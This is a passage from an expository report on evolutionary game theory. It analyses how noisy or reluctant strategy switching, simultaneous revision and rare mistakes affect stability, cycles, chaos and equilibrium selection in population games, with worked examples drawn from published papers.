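Stephenson also measured how often players switched at each payoff difference. The article plots these rates as a curve and gives numbers only for the logit curve fitted to them, with a noise level of 0.599 dollars a minute and an adjustment speed of 0.674. The speed multiplies the logit probability, which gives these switching rates:

| Gain from switching, dollars a minute | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | +2 |
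|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted switching rate | 2% | 11% | 20% | 34% | 47% | 57% | 65% |

Under a sign-preserving rule, the first four columns would be all zeros. The measured rates rose smoothly with the gain, without the jump at zero that exact best response predicts, and players often moved to the target that paid less. At the fitted values, ρ₀/s is about $1.20, so the equilibrium should be stable for C = 0 and C = 0.20 and unstable for C = 2.40, which is consistent with the dispersion.

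Some of these moves may not have been mistakes. Payoffs in a cycle keep changing, so a player who reacts a second late can reach a target just as it becomes the worse one, and a player who anticipates the change will move before the target becomes the better one. Mistakes also cost little. At the typical distance in the version without coordination, the two targets' payoffs differed by roughly 50 cents a minute, or less than one cent a second.

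Even so, a rule under which nobody ever switches to a worse strategy does not fit these data, which counts against exact best response, pairwise comparison and the pure form of the tempered rule. Reluctance to switch could still be part of the explanation. The fitted speed below one means that players often kept their strategy even when switching would have raised their payoff substantially, but logit players who revised their strategies less often would do the same.

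Theorists often assume sign preservation because it helps make steady states coincide with Nash equilibria. Stephenson concludes that if people regularly violate it, long-run behaviour may often fail to match a Nash equilibrium. The attacker-defender game cannot test this, since its Nash and logit equilibria are the same state.

### When payoffs depend on an epidemic

Random choice can also calm a system in which payoffs depend on more than what people do. Maitra, Paarporn and Eksin (2026), in *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning*, model a disease that people can catch repeatedly. A share I of the population is infected and a share x takes protective measures, which reduce transmission:

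dI/dt = β(1 − x)I(1 − I) − γI

Here β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate. People use logit choice to decide whether to protect themselves. Protection has a lower payoff than going without when nobody is infected, and can have a higher one when many people are.

In the first example, β is 0.75 and γ is 0.45. The disease dies out when precision is below 1.69. Above that, infection persists because people notice that protection has little benefit when the disease is rare, and they give it up. At a precision of 2.95, 35 per cent protect themselves and about 8 per cent are infected. At 7.09, 25 per cent protect themselves and 20 per cent are infected. As precision increases further, the population approaches a state where nobody protects themselves and 40 per cent are infected. Replicator players cannot eliminate the disease in this example.

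This benefit of imprecision depends on how people choose when they are careless. With two options, players who choose completely at random protect themselves half the time, which happens to be enough to stop this disease. If careless people mostly left themselves unprotected, their mistakes would not help.

The second example has β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, and a steady state in which half the population takes precautions and a fifth is infected. Both options pay the same there, so it is a steady state at every precision. Whether it is stable depends on a sum of three terms:

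0.075λ − 1 − 0.05

The first term arises because, at this level of infection, protection becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The −1 is again the pull of random choice, and the −0.05 is the tendency of infection to return to its steady level. The sum is zero at λ = 14. In the simulations of Maitra and colleagues, play and infection settle at a precision of 13.5 and keep oscillating at 14.5.

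The replicator dynamic also oscillates in this example. After 600 units of time, on average about 39 per cent of people protect themselves and 27 per cent are infected. Logit players with lower precision instead reach a steady state where 50 per cent protect themselves and 20 per cent are infected.

Reluctance does matter in this model, because the infection changes at its own pace. If people follow the tempered rule with Q(gap) = q × gap, linearising the same equations gives 0.15q − 0.05 in place of the sum above, so the steady state is stable when q is below one third. When people respond slowly enough, the infection has time to settle between their changes of behaviour, whereas in the attacker-defender game slower players only follow the same spiral more slowly. Likewise, the replicator dynamic would settle near this steady state if it ran at less than two thirds of the speed that Maitra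 and colleagues assume, so their comparison between logit choice and imitation partly reflects how fast people imitate.

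## How many players revise at once

Slower players follow the same path at a lower speed only if they revise independently, so that few revise in any short interval and those who revise later can see the result. But many choices are nearly simultaneous. Commuters leave home at about the same hour with yesterday's traffic in mind, and Wagner (2013), in *The Explanatory Relevance of Nash Equilibrium*, gives the example of pupils who choose their clothes each morning and are stuck with them all day. The step size p is the share of the population that revises at the same time, before anyone sees the new state. So far in this report, p has been practically zero.

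### Three rules in one small game

Take two strategies and let x be the share of players using the first, whose payoff advantage is a(1/2 − x). The number a measures how strongly payoffs punish crowding. In continuous time, best response, tempered best response and logit choice all bring the population to one half. Now let time pass in periods. In each period a random share p of the players revises, using the payoffs of the period before:

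new x = (1 − p)x + p × (share of revisers who end up on the first strategy)

Under exact best response, all revisers choose the first strategy when x is slightly below one half. About half of them were already playing it, so x rises by about p/2 and lands above one half. In the next period all revisers choose the second strategy, and x falls back below one half. Eventually x alternates between two values that are p/(2 − p) apart, which is close to p/2 when p is small. The size of the jumps does not depend on a, so they are just as large when the better strategy pays only slightly more.

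For logit choice, write y for the deviation x − 1/2. Close to one half, a reviser picks the first strategy with probability 1/2 − (λa/4)y. Putting this into the equation gives

new y = (1 − p − pλa/4) y

The population settles if the multiplier in brackets lies above −1, which means

p(1 + λa/4) < 2

If everybody revises at once (p = 1), the population settles only if λa is below 4. At λa = 4, 12 per cent of revisers still choose the worse strategy even when nobody uses the first strategy and its advantage is largest. If half the population revises, λa only has to be below 12. Above the limit, the population alternates. With p = 1 and λa = 5, for example, the share using the first strategy jumps between 0.145 and 0.855.

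Tempered players move only if they are on the worse strategy, which is true of about half the revisers near the equilibrium. They switch with a probability of roughly Q′ × a × |y|, where Q′ is the slope of Q at zero. The multiplier is therefore 1 − paQ′/2, and the population settles if

p × a × Q′ < 4

If switching costs are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, Q′ is one divided by that maximum. When everyone revises, the population settles near one half if the maximum cost exceeds a/4, which is half the largest possible gain from switching. If Q instead rises like the square root of the gap, its slope at zero is infinite and the population never settles, however small p is.

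| Share revising each period | Best response alternates between | Logit settles if λa is below | Tempered settles if aQ′ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0 and 1 | 4 | 4 |
| one half | 0.333 and 0.667 | 12 | 8 |
| one in ten | 0.474 and 0.526 | 76 | 40 |
| one in a hundred | 0.4975 and 0.5025 | 796 | 400 |

The last two columns use different units, but near the equilibrium a tempered population with Q′ = λ/2 responds to payoffs as strongly as a logit population with precision λ. On this scale, the tempered population remains stable for λa up to 8 when everybody revises, twice the logit limit. Half of all logit revisers change strategy even when payoffs are equal. If everybody revises, this random switching alone returns the population to one half in a single period, and any response to payoffs pushes it past. The same random switching damped the attacker-defender cycles, where players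 revised independently.

### Reluctance that only slows the clock, and reluctance that dampens

In continuous time, the players who switch with probability 0.25 whatever the gain follow the best response path at a quarter of the speed. If everybody can revise at once, the same reluctance narrows the alternation from between 0 and 1 to between 0.429 and 0.571.

When moves are spread out, players can see earlier moves and stop switching once the payoff gap closes, so the speed of switching doesn't affect the path. When moves are simultaneous, players can't see each other's moves in time to stop, and the population overshoots by however many people were willing to move. A low revision probability limits that number. An experimenter who finds that people often stay put therefore also needs to know whether they moved together to tell whether this stabilises play.

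### Imitation in discrete time

Overshooting can produce more than a simple alternation. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, take a game in which two players meet at random and earn something only if they choose differently. Let x* be the equilibrium share of the first strategy, and scale payoffs so that its advantage is x* − x. They compare three processes with a step size δ, which here measures how far shares move in one period:

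- *Offspring.* The number of players using each strategy grows by a factor of 1 + δ × payoff.
- *Copying.* Players follow proportional imitation, so new x = x + δx(1 − x)(x* − x).
- *Exponential weights.* Players score strategies by their accumulated payoffs, and the ratio of the two shares is multiplied by exp(δ(x* − x)) each period.

As δ goes to zero, all three turn into the replicator dynamic, which converges to x* from every mixed starting point. With larger steps, they behave differently. Under copying and exponential weights, x* loses stability when δ exceeds 2/(x*(1 − x*)), which is 8 if x* is one half. The population then alternates between a high and a low state. As δ grows further, this alternation can become unstable and give way to a cycle of four states, then eight, with each doubling needing a smaller increase in δ than the last. The dynamics become chaotic beyond the end of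 this sequence. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos define chaos as the existence of an uncountable set of starting points such that any two paths from it come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often.

The table gives their approximate values of δ for x* = 0.45. A cycle of three states is a standard sign of chaos in one-variable maps.

| | Offspring | Copying | Exponential weights |
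|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium loses stability | never | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Cycle of two gives way to four | never | 10.5 | 25 |
| Cycle of three appears | never | 12.5 | 55.5 |

The offspring process has no upper limit on δ because its growth factors are divided by the population's average growth. In this game, a very large δ takes the population almost exactly to x* in one generation. Under copying, the population settles at every permitted δ if x* is below one third or above two thirds. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that copying is chaotic at the largest permitted values of δ if x* lies between about 0.444 and 0.556. Exponential weights lead to chaos at large enough δ for every x* except one half, where the population alternates.

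An imitator who meets one person per period copies that person with probability δ times the payoff difference. With x* = 0.45 the difference can reach 0.55, so δ can be at most 1.8 if the probability is never to exceed one. That is far below the unstable range. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos require only that the population shares stay between zero and one. To produce the lasting overshooting in the copying result, imitators who meet one person per period would have to copy with certainty once the difference exceeds about an eighth, and copying would then no longer follow the proportional rule.

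### Whether equilibrium still explains anything

Wagner reaches a similar result with imitative logit, in which players copy others with a weight that grows exponentially with payoff. If everybody revises at once, this gives the same formula as exponential weights, with a precision b in place of δ. In Wagner's example the first strategy's advantage is 1 − 3x, where x is the share of the population using it, so the equilibrium share is one third. Linearising shows that this equilibrium is stable for b below 3.

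The population converges at b = 1 and cycles at b = 3.5. Wagner reports a cycle of four states in the second case, but iterating the formula from the same starting point gives a cycle of only two, about 0.10 and 0.56. At b = 5 play is chaotic. At b = 15 it repeats every three periods. Almost nobody plays the first strategy for two periods, and almost everybody plays it in the third.

Wagner concludes that showing a behaviour to be a Nash equilibrium does not by itself explain it, since a plausible learning process may never reach that equilibrium, even in a game with two strategies and one equilibrium. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had argued that people caught in a lasting cycle would eventually notice and exploit it. Wagner replies that stupidity does not cause the failure to converge, since only the less responsive players, those with low b, converge. Wagner adds that nobody can predict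 a chaotic path, because small measurement errors grow exponentially.

The second half of this reply is weaker than it sounds. A player who wants to do better than the crowd needs to forecast only one period ahead, and at b = 5 an error in the estimated log-odds of the two strategies grows at most 2.75-fold per period. But exploiting the pattern may not remove it. Dindo and Tuinstra (2010), in *A class of evolutionary models for participation games with negative feedback*, simulated populations in which people choose among rules for forecasting how many others will take part in a project. Adding rules designed to exploit regularities in past participation made participation more irregular, and it still did not settle.

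Two facts qualify Wagner's conclusion. First, the log-odds of the first strategy change by b(1 − 3x) each period and stay within bounds, so the long-run average of x is exactly one third, whether play cycles or is chaotic. Equilibrium therefore predicts the average correctly, though it is wrong in nearly every period. Second, the conclusion holds only when play moves in large steps. If a share p of the population revises, the condition for settling becomes p × b < 3, so even players with b = 15 settle if fewer than a fifth of them revise together.

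### Overshooting or chance

In *Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, Bednarik and Hofbauer (2017) let a fixed share of the population switch to the best response together. The equilibrium then repels play whatever the size of that share, even in games where wins exceed losses and the continuous dynamic converges. Play ends up in a ring around the equilibrium. In the zero-sum game, with a tenth of the population revising together, Paper's share lies between 0.367 and 0.478 when Rock's falls through one third. With a hundredth revising, it lies between 0.337 and 0.387. The outer edge of the ring shrinks in proportion to the revising share if wins exceed losses, but only with its square root in the zero-sum game.

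Bednarik and Hofbauer think this fits the persistent cycles in the stable game of Cason and colleagues, who had also suspected overshooting, better than the continuous dynamic does. In theory, overshooting occurs above a critical step size. They expected the smallest steps when mixtures moved slowly and the largest when players chose pure strategies in rounds, and play did stray further from equilibrium where they expected larger steps. The required step sizes are also plausible. Linearising the logit rule for the stable game gives a critical step of about one third at a precision of 0.18 per point. If all players revise in every round, any precision above about 0.06 prevents convergence.

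Chance could also cause those cycles, but its effect shrinks as the group grows. If N players independently choose a strategy with probability s, the variance of the share choosing it is s(1 − s)/N. For s = 1/2, the standard deviation is 0.18 with eight players, as large as the swings in many cycles, and 0.016 with a thousand. Dindo and Tuinstra report an Amsterdam experiment in which six groups of seven people decided fifty times whether to join a project with room for four. The participation rate had a standard deviation of 0.169, compared with 0.187 if players randomised independently with the equilibrium probability.

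Yet those players changed their decision only 14 times on average, compared with the 24 expected from independent randomising, and 73 per cent of the changes came straight after a round in which the other choice would have paid more. A group's behaviour can therefore look random even when its members are reluctant to switch and respond to payoffs.

Chance and overshooting also reinforce each other. If the multiplier in the two-strategy game is −0.9, each deviation flips sign and shrinks by only a tenth. If a new random shock then hits the group every period, the variance of its deviations is more than five times that of the shocks, even though the equilibrium is stable. Running the same game with eight players and with eighty, while keeping the share that revises together constant, could separate the two causes. With eighty players, fluctuations due to chance should be about a third as large,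 but true overshooting should be undiminished.

### Fluctuations in growing populations

*From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2023) examines what happens to fluctuations as a population grows. One randomly chosen player revises at a time, and all players are best responders. Coordinators adopt an option once enough others have it, anticoordinators adopt it only while few others do, and the thresholds differ from person to person. Finite populations that mix the two kinds may fluctuate forever. In one example, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi started with 12 anticoordinators and 18 coordinators and scaled the population up from 30 to 3,840. The highest and lowest shares using the first option drew closer with each doubling and finally merged.

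Their proof shows that the large-population limit is a differential inclusion, like the best response dynamic, and that a growing population stays close to the inclusion's recurrent states in the long run. Every solution of the inclusion converges to an equilibrium, so the amplitude of the fluctuations goes to zero with probability one as the population grows.

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, add people who copy whoever currently earns most. The result still holds, with one exception. If two types earn exactly the same from opposite options over a range of states, and nobody earns more, the imitators have no reason to prefer either option and can drift back and forth forever. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, prove the same for populations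 made up entirely of imitators, and in their simulations with up to 1,048 players, the range narrows.

Play can become less stable as the group grows. In Dindo and Tuinstra's participation game, joining is profitable only if fewer than a fixed number of others join. In a small group, one more participant changes the odds of crowding a little, while in a large group a slight rise in the participation rate makes crowding almost certain. The steepness of the payoff difference, a, therefore grows roughly with the square root of the group's size. For one of their imitation rules, with a return of 1, a cost of one half and room for half the group, the equilibrium loses stability at about 100 players.

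The results of Aghaeeyan and Ramazi depend on players revising one at a time, which makes the step size 1/N, so larger populations take smaller steps. This assumption matters in their own example, where people decide whether to stay enrolled for a free flu shot and each reconsiders when a reminder arrives. The population is 69 per cent imitators, 19 per cent anticoordinators and 12 per cent coordinators, and enrolment should settle at about 28.6 per cent. Because fluctuations shrink as the population grows, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi infer that large swings in real enrolment data would probably have outside causes, such as a flu wave, a change of policy or a vaccine shortage.

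Enrolment can behave differently if the clinic sends its reminders to a random tenth of the population at a time. With the same payoffs and an unlimited population, when enrolment is just below the equilibrium of 28.6 per cent, everyone in the next batch enrols and the total jumps to nearly 36 per cent. Later batches slowly lower it until it falls below the equilibrium, about 22 batches later, and the next batch raises it again. The clinic's mailing schedule alone could therefore cause regular swings of seven percentage points at any population size.

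## Coordination games: which equilibrium is reached

In most of the games so far, people did better by choosing differently from others, and there was one equilibrium, which the population might or might not reach. When people want to do what others do, there are usually several equilibria, and the starting point decides which one the population approaches. Reluctance to switch might also affect the outcome, because people who switch early change the best choice for those who switch later.

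With two strategies and identical players, payoff-dependent switching changes how fast the population moves but not its direction. In the earlier game, strategies 1 and 2 earn x₁ and 2x₂, with a tie at x₁ = 2/3. If 60 per cent use strategy 1, strategy 2 earns 0.2 more. Under best response, strategy 1's share falls to 6 per cent after 2.3 units of time. Under the tempered rule with Q(gap) = gap/2, only one in ten revising players switches at first, and the same fall takes 4.5 units. The population converges to strategy 2 under both rules. Identical players agree on which strategy is better, so everyone who switches at a given moment moves in the same direction, and the population can never cross the tie. A minimum switching cost could stop the population close to the tie but could not reverse its direction.

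### The right number of participants, but the wrong people

This argument fails when people disagree about which strategy is better. Zusai shows how with a game in which people choose whether to join an activity that becomes more attractive as others join. If a share x participates, every participant gets a payoff of (49x − 1)/20. Anyone who stays out gets her own outside option θ, which lies between 0 and 3. The share of people with an outside option below θ is √(θ + 1) − 1, so low values are more common than high ones.

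A person wants to participate if her outside option is below (49x − 1)/20. In equilibrium, the share who want to participate equals the share who do:

√((49x − 1)/20 + 1) − 1 = x

Adding 1 to both sides and squaring gives 20x² − 9x + 1 = 0, with the solutions 0.2 and 0.25. Nobody participating is also an equilibrium, because participating would then have a payoff of −0.05, which is worse than every outside option. When participation is between 0.2 and 0.25, more people want to participate than currently do, and when it is below 0.2, fewer want to. So under best response, 0.2 is unstable, and 0 and 0.25 are stable.

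If exactly a quarter of the population participates at first, and these are the agents with the highest outside options, all above 2.06, then each of them would gain at least 1.5 by leaving, because participation pays 0.56. Another quarter of the population has outside options below 0.56 and would gain by joining, but by no more than 0.56.

Under best response, the total stays at 0.25 while the two groups change places, as Ely and Sandholm's aggregation result implies.

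For the tempered rule, Zusai uses the cube of the payoff gap as the switching rate. The cube can be as large as 28, so we divide it by 30 to get a probability, which slows the population down without changing its path. At the start, 26 per cent of revising participants leave, while 0.16 per cent of the revisers who would like to join do so, and total participation falls immediately. This lowers the payoff from participating, so the remaining participants have more reason to leave and others have less reason to join. The table shows approximate values from a step-by-step calculation.

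| Time | Share participating | Payoff from participating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 7.5 | 0.015 | −0.01 |

Once the share is below 1/49, or about 2 per cent, participation has a lower payoff than the worst outside option, so nobody joins any more and the total goes to zero.

Zusai proves the collapse by bounding participation from above, without tracing its actual path. The bound assumes that each person keeps their initial switching rate. This overstates participation, because people leave faster and join more slowly as the total falls. The bound falls below 1/49, so actual participation does too.

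The total starts exactly at an equilibrium and moves steadily away from it, without overshooting, because the people with the most to gain act first and all of them are leaving. Zusai also shows that when Q keeps rising with the gap, a total stays at an equilibrium if and only if, for every size of gain, as many people want to join as want to leave. Equal numbers overall are enough only under best response.

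### Stability whoever participates

The equilibrium at 0.25 is still stable in the ordinary sense. Starting from this equilibrium, if a few participants swap places with non-participants, the tempered dynamic returns to it. Zusai therefore defines a stronger notion, distributional stability, which requires the total to converge to its equilibrium value from every nearby starting total, regardless of who participates. In the example, zero participation is distributionally stable and 0.25 is not.

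To find such equilibria, Zusai looks for critical masses, which are levels of total participation at which participation falls (or rises) regardless of who is participating. Zusai gives 0.10 as one, but the paper's sufficient condition holds only up to about 0.035. At 0.10, participation rises at first if the participants are those with outside options between 0.10 and 0.32. The collapse does not depend on this figure, because the path passes both 0.10 and 0.035.

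The standard can also affect which equilibrium is reached. Suppose the switching probability Q rises with the payoff gap until the gap reaches a ceiling, then stays constant. With a ceiling near zero, the outcome is the same as under best response. As the ceiling rises, fewer equilibria survive. In the example, both 0 and 0.25 pass Zusai's test while the ceiling is below 1/1600, and only 0 passes above that. The test is a little too strict, because with switching costs spread evenly up to the ceiling, 0.25 remains distributionally stable until the ceiling reaches about 1/800. Both thresholds are tiny compared with outside options of up to 3. The equilibrium at 0.25 is fragile because the marginal person would gain at most 1/1600 by joining at any total between 0.2 and 0.25, so the example shows what can happen rather than what usually does.

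With three strategies, the effect does not require such a precise balance. In an example from *Nonaggregable evolutionary dynamics under payoff heterogeneity* (Zusai, 2017), strategy B has payoff 1 + x_B − x_C and strategy C has payoff 1 + x_C − x_B. Strategy A has payoff 1.4 for half the population and 1.1 for the other half, regardless of what others do. Nearly all of the first half start on B, and nearly all of the second half start on C.

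Under best response, both groups leave for A equally fast, so B and C stay equally common, each with a payoff of 1, and everybody ends up on A. Under the tempered rule with Q(gap) = gap/2, the first group leaves B four times as fast as the second leaves C, because it has four times as much to gain. C becomes more common than B, and after a little over one unit of time its payoff exceeds 1.1, so the second group now prefers to stay. Once B is nearly empty, C's payoff exceeds 1.4, and the people who went to A move on to C. Everybody ends up on C with a payoff of 2, which is better for both groups than A. In Zusai's simulations with 10,000 agents of each type, the path also bends towards C.

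Zusai suggests that the wrong people could come to participate through rare shuffles that change people's tastes but not their current choices, and conjectures that the distributionally stable equilibria are the ones a population would keep returning to after such shuffles. Most of the literature on equilibrium selection instead studies rare mistakes.

### Rare mistakes

A tempered population never leaves an equilibrium in which everybody plays a strictly best strategy. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied finite populations in which a revising player mistakenly picks a strategy that is not best with some small probability ε. However small ε is, enough mistakes will eventually coincide to carry the population from any equilibrium to any other, so the long-run share of time it spends in each state no longer depends on where it started.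 As ε goes to zero, the population typically spends nearly all its time in one equilibrium, which theorists call stochastically stable.

In an example with 100 players and two strategies, 0 and 1, the payoff from strategy 1 is 0.1 lower than from strategy 0 when fewer than 60 per cent of players use strategy 1, and 0.5 higher when at least 60 per cent do.

1. If everybody uses strategy 0, about 60 players must switch by mistake before strategy 1 becomes better. The probability is of the order of ε⁶⁰.
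2. If everybody uses strategy 1, about 40 mistakes are enough, with a probability of the order of ε⁴⁰.
3. The population therefore leaves strategy 1 far more often than strategy 0. As ε goes to zero, it spends almost all its time on strategy 0.

Uniform mistakes thus favour the strategy that is the best response in more than half of all population states. In a two-strategy coordination game, this is called the risk-dominant strategy.

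In the same year, Lawrence Blume studied logit choice, in which players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. When the precision λ is high, a mistake that loses d has a probability of about e^(−λd). The 60 mistakes that lead away from strategy 0 lose only 0.1 each, so their joint probability is on the order of e^(−6λ). The 40 mistakes that lead away from strategy 1 lose 0.5 each, so their joint probability is on the order of e^(−20λ). The population therefore stays at strategy 1 longer, which reverses the long-run prediction.

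*Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) covers such rules with one formula. The formula uses the rate at which the probability of a mistake vanishes under each rule as noise falls. Adding up these rates from an equilibrium to the tie measures how hard that equilibrium is to escape, and the population spends its time at the one that is hardest to escape. Probit choice, the third rule in the table, is like logit choice but with normally distributed payoff shocks.

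| Mistakes | Cost of a mistake that loses d | Escape from strategy 0 | Escape from strategy 1 | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | strategy 0 |
| Logit | d | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | strategy 1 |
| Probit | d²/4 | 0.0015 | 0.025 | strategy 1 |

The rules can also select different equilibria when payoffs change smoothly. Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* illustrates this with a stag hunt in which hunting hare always gives a payoff of 2, and hunting stag gives s times the square of the share of players who hunt stag. Everyone is better off hunting stag together if s is above 2, but in the long run the population hunts stag only if s exceeds about 5.4 with probit mistakes, 6 with logit mistakes and 8 with uniform mistakes.

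Sandholm also proves exactly when the choice of rule does not matter. No rule in Sandholm's class selects against a strategy if, for every a ≥ 0, the share of population states at which that strategy is ahead in payoff by more than a is at least as large as the share at which the other strategy is. Otherwise, some rule does. In the example with 100 players, strategy 0 is ahead at more states, but only strategy 1 is ever ahead by more than 0.1, so the prediction depends on the rule. If players meet at random in pairs, payoffs change linearly with the population state, and the risk-dominant strategy always meets the condition.

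Tempering does not change these results, because Sandholm's formula counts only moves to a worse strategy. Players can hesitate before returning to the better one, as long as their probability of returning does not vanish as mistakes become rare.

In a large population, the very long run takes too long to arrive, so history determines the outcome over any period that people could observe, unless most interaction is among a few neighbours. Suppose all ten members of a group use strategy 0, and all revise at once with a logit precision of 50. Each makes a mistake with a probability of 0.7 per cent, and the chance that six do so together is about one in 50 billion. For 60 mistakes among 100 players, the chance is about one in 10¹⁰².

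### The same replicator dynamic, opposite long runs

Two rules with the same equation of motion can lead to different long-run outcomes. In Sandholm's example, strategy 0 earns 2 and strategy 1 earns 1 + 2x, where x is the share of players using strategy 1, so the payoffs are equal at x = 1/2. Under the first rule, a player copies someone with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. Under the second, a dissatisfied player copies someone at random, with a probability proportional to 4 minus the player's own payoff, as in the earlier example of imitation. Both rules produce the replicator dynamic. One player is committed to each strategy, so there is always someone to copy.

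When nearly everybody uses strategy 0, it pays 2 and strategy 1 pays 1. If agents copy success, a meeting between the two strategies is then twice as likely to end in a switch to strategy 0 as in a switch to strategy 1. If they copy out of dissatisfaction, the odds are three to two. When nearly everybody uses strategy 1, it pays 3 and strategy 0 pays 2, and the odds in favour of strategy 1 are three to two with copying of success and two to one with dissatisfaction. The replicator dynamic is the same under both rules because it depends only on the differences between flows, but the probability of a long run of unlikely switches depends on their ratios. In a large population, copying success therefore leads in the long run to strategy 0, where everybody earns 2, while copying out of dissatisfaction leads to strategy 1, where everybody earns 3.

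### Can mistakes justify any equilibrium?

These disagreements matter more because there is no natural way to model mistakes. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, argue that without a theory of why people make mistakes, the method predicts nothing. In their example, two players earn 8 each if both choose strategy 1 and 6 each if both choose strategy 2. If they choose differently, the one on strategy 1 earns 0 and the other earns 4. Strategy 2 is better once more than 40 per cent of the population use it, so it is risk dominant, although everyone would earn more if all chose strategy 1.

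If everyone makes mistakes at the same rate, the population ends up at strategy 2. But people who already earn the highest payoff in the game may experiment less often than people who earn 6. Suppose the mistake probability is ε where strategy 2 is better and ε^α where strategy 1 is better. Leaving strategy 1 takes mistakes by 40 per cent of the population, and leaving strategy 2 takes mistakes by 60 per cent. Strategy 1 therefore lasts longer if 0.4α exceeds 0.6, or α exceeds 1.5. With α = 2 and ε = 0.01, for example, people make one mistake in a hundred decisions where strategy 2 is better and one in ten thousand where strategy 1 is better.

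Their theorem generalizes this. For any effect that mistakes have on play, and any long-run outcome that the process without mistakes allows, some pattern of vanishing mistake rates leads to that outcome. The rates must vanish at different speeds in different states. If people remain only three times as careful in some states as in others while mistakes become rare, the results of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and of Young, do not change.

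In van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, players can reduce their mistakes through effort, but eliminating them completely would be infinitely costly. A player chooses her mistake probability so that a further reduction would cost as much as it saves. With one of the effort costs in the paper, ε − ln ε weighted by δ, this gives

ε = δ / (δ + loss)

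where the loss is what a mistake costs on average. Suppose a player who loses control picks each strategy half the time. In Bergin and Lipman's game, she then loses 2 on average if everyone else is on strategy 1, and 3 if they are on strategy 2. With δ = 0.03, she makes mistakes 1.5 per cent of the time in the first case and 1.0 per cent in the second. As δ falls, both probabilities fall in proportion, so the pattern that Bergin and Lipman need does not arise. Under mild conditions on the cost of effort, van Damme and Weibull recover the original results.

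Attention to losses favours risk dominance when identical players meet in pairs, because a player always loses more by mistakenly abandoning the risk-dominant strategy when everybody uses it than by mistakenly abandoning the other strategy when everybody uses that. Under logit choice, the escape costs in Bergin and Lipman's game are 0.8 for strategy 1 and 1.8 for strategy 2, a wider gap than the 0.4 and 0.6 under uniform mistakes. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this attention to losses, rather than the cost of control, produces the result, which makes the result look less dependent on the details of van Damme and Weibull's model.

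Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, shows that in games between randomly paired players, the risk-dominant strategy prevails if the odds of a mistake depend only on the payoff difference and not on which strategy is better. If the odds also depend on which strategy is better, the other strategy prevails in at least one coordination game. Bergin and Lipman's players violate the first condition, because those on strategy 1 would be more careful than those on strategy 2 even if the losses were equal.

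Other replies change the setting. In *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi study players who interact only with some of the others. They find that, for any given pattern of mistakes, the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails once the population is large enough. A ring on which everyone plays with two neighbours suggests why. A player with one neighbour on each strategy prefers the risk-dominant one, so if two adjacent players adopt it by mistake, it can spread around the whole ring, however large the population.

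In *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, Nax and Newton (2021) let players anticipate others' responses to any depth instead of assuming that nobody else will move. A generalized form of risk dominance still determines the long-run outcome, as long as mistakes that lose more payoff are no more likely than those that lose less. If some players choose at random, there can be several long-run outcomes. With two populations, mistakes in either one can start the escape from an equilibrium. In *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, Staudigl (2012) uses optimal control theory to find the most likely escape route under each of the three mistake rules.

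These replies are convincing if mistakes are slips, which people try harder to avoid when more is at stake. They are less convincing if mistakes are experiments, because a satisfied player has little reason to experiment even when trying the other strategy would lower her payoff only slightly. A rule based only on payoff losses does not account for satisfaction.

### Taxing the old option or removing it

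Policy can also move a population out of an inferior equilibrium. *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* compares a tax on the old option with a ban, in a model where players follow a logit rule and face a fixed cost of leaving the default. In its example, two players earn 6 each if both keep the old option and 7 each if both choose the new one. If they choose differently, the player with the old option earns 1 and the other earns 2. The fixed cost of choosing the new option is 1.5. If a share p of the population uses the old option and the tax on it is t, the new option's payoff advantage is 4.5 − 10p + t.

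At a low precision of 0.2, there is one logit equilibrium. The old option's share is 55 per cent without a tax, 50 per cent with a tax of 0.5 and 45 per cent with a tax of 1. The tax needed to make both options equally common is 0.5 at any precision. No finite tax eliminates the old option, but removing it from the available choices ends its use immediately, however reluctant people are.

The paper concludes that the necessary tax does not depend on how precisely people choose, but in the example this holds only when precision is below 0.4, where there can be only one equilibrium. The paper's calculation uses a precision of 1, at which there are two stable equilibria without a tax, one with over 99 per cent of people on the old option and one with about 1 per cent. A population that starts on the old option stays there until the tax exceeds about 2.3, or 5.5 with exact best response. The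 necessary tax therefore rises with precision when people's choices keep each other on the old option.

At a precision of 1, a ban could also be temporary. If the government lifted it after everybody had switched, the old option's share would stay near 1 per cent, but at a precision of 0.2 it would return to 55 per cent. A temporary tax above 2.3 would work too, but to set it without guessing, the government would need to know people's precision and reluctance.

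The paper finds that a ban always gives higher welfare than a tax, but its welfare measure leaves out the cost of 1.5. If people really bear this cost every time they use the new option, they end up with 5.5 after the ban, less than the 6 they would earn if everyone kept the old one. If they bear it only once, the extra payoff of 1 per round makes up for it by the second round. Whether the ban helps them therefore depends on what their reluctance consists of, which cannot be determined from their choices alone.

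## How people's switching depends on payoffs in experiments

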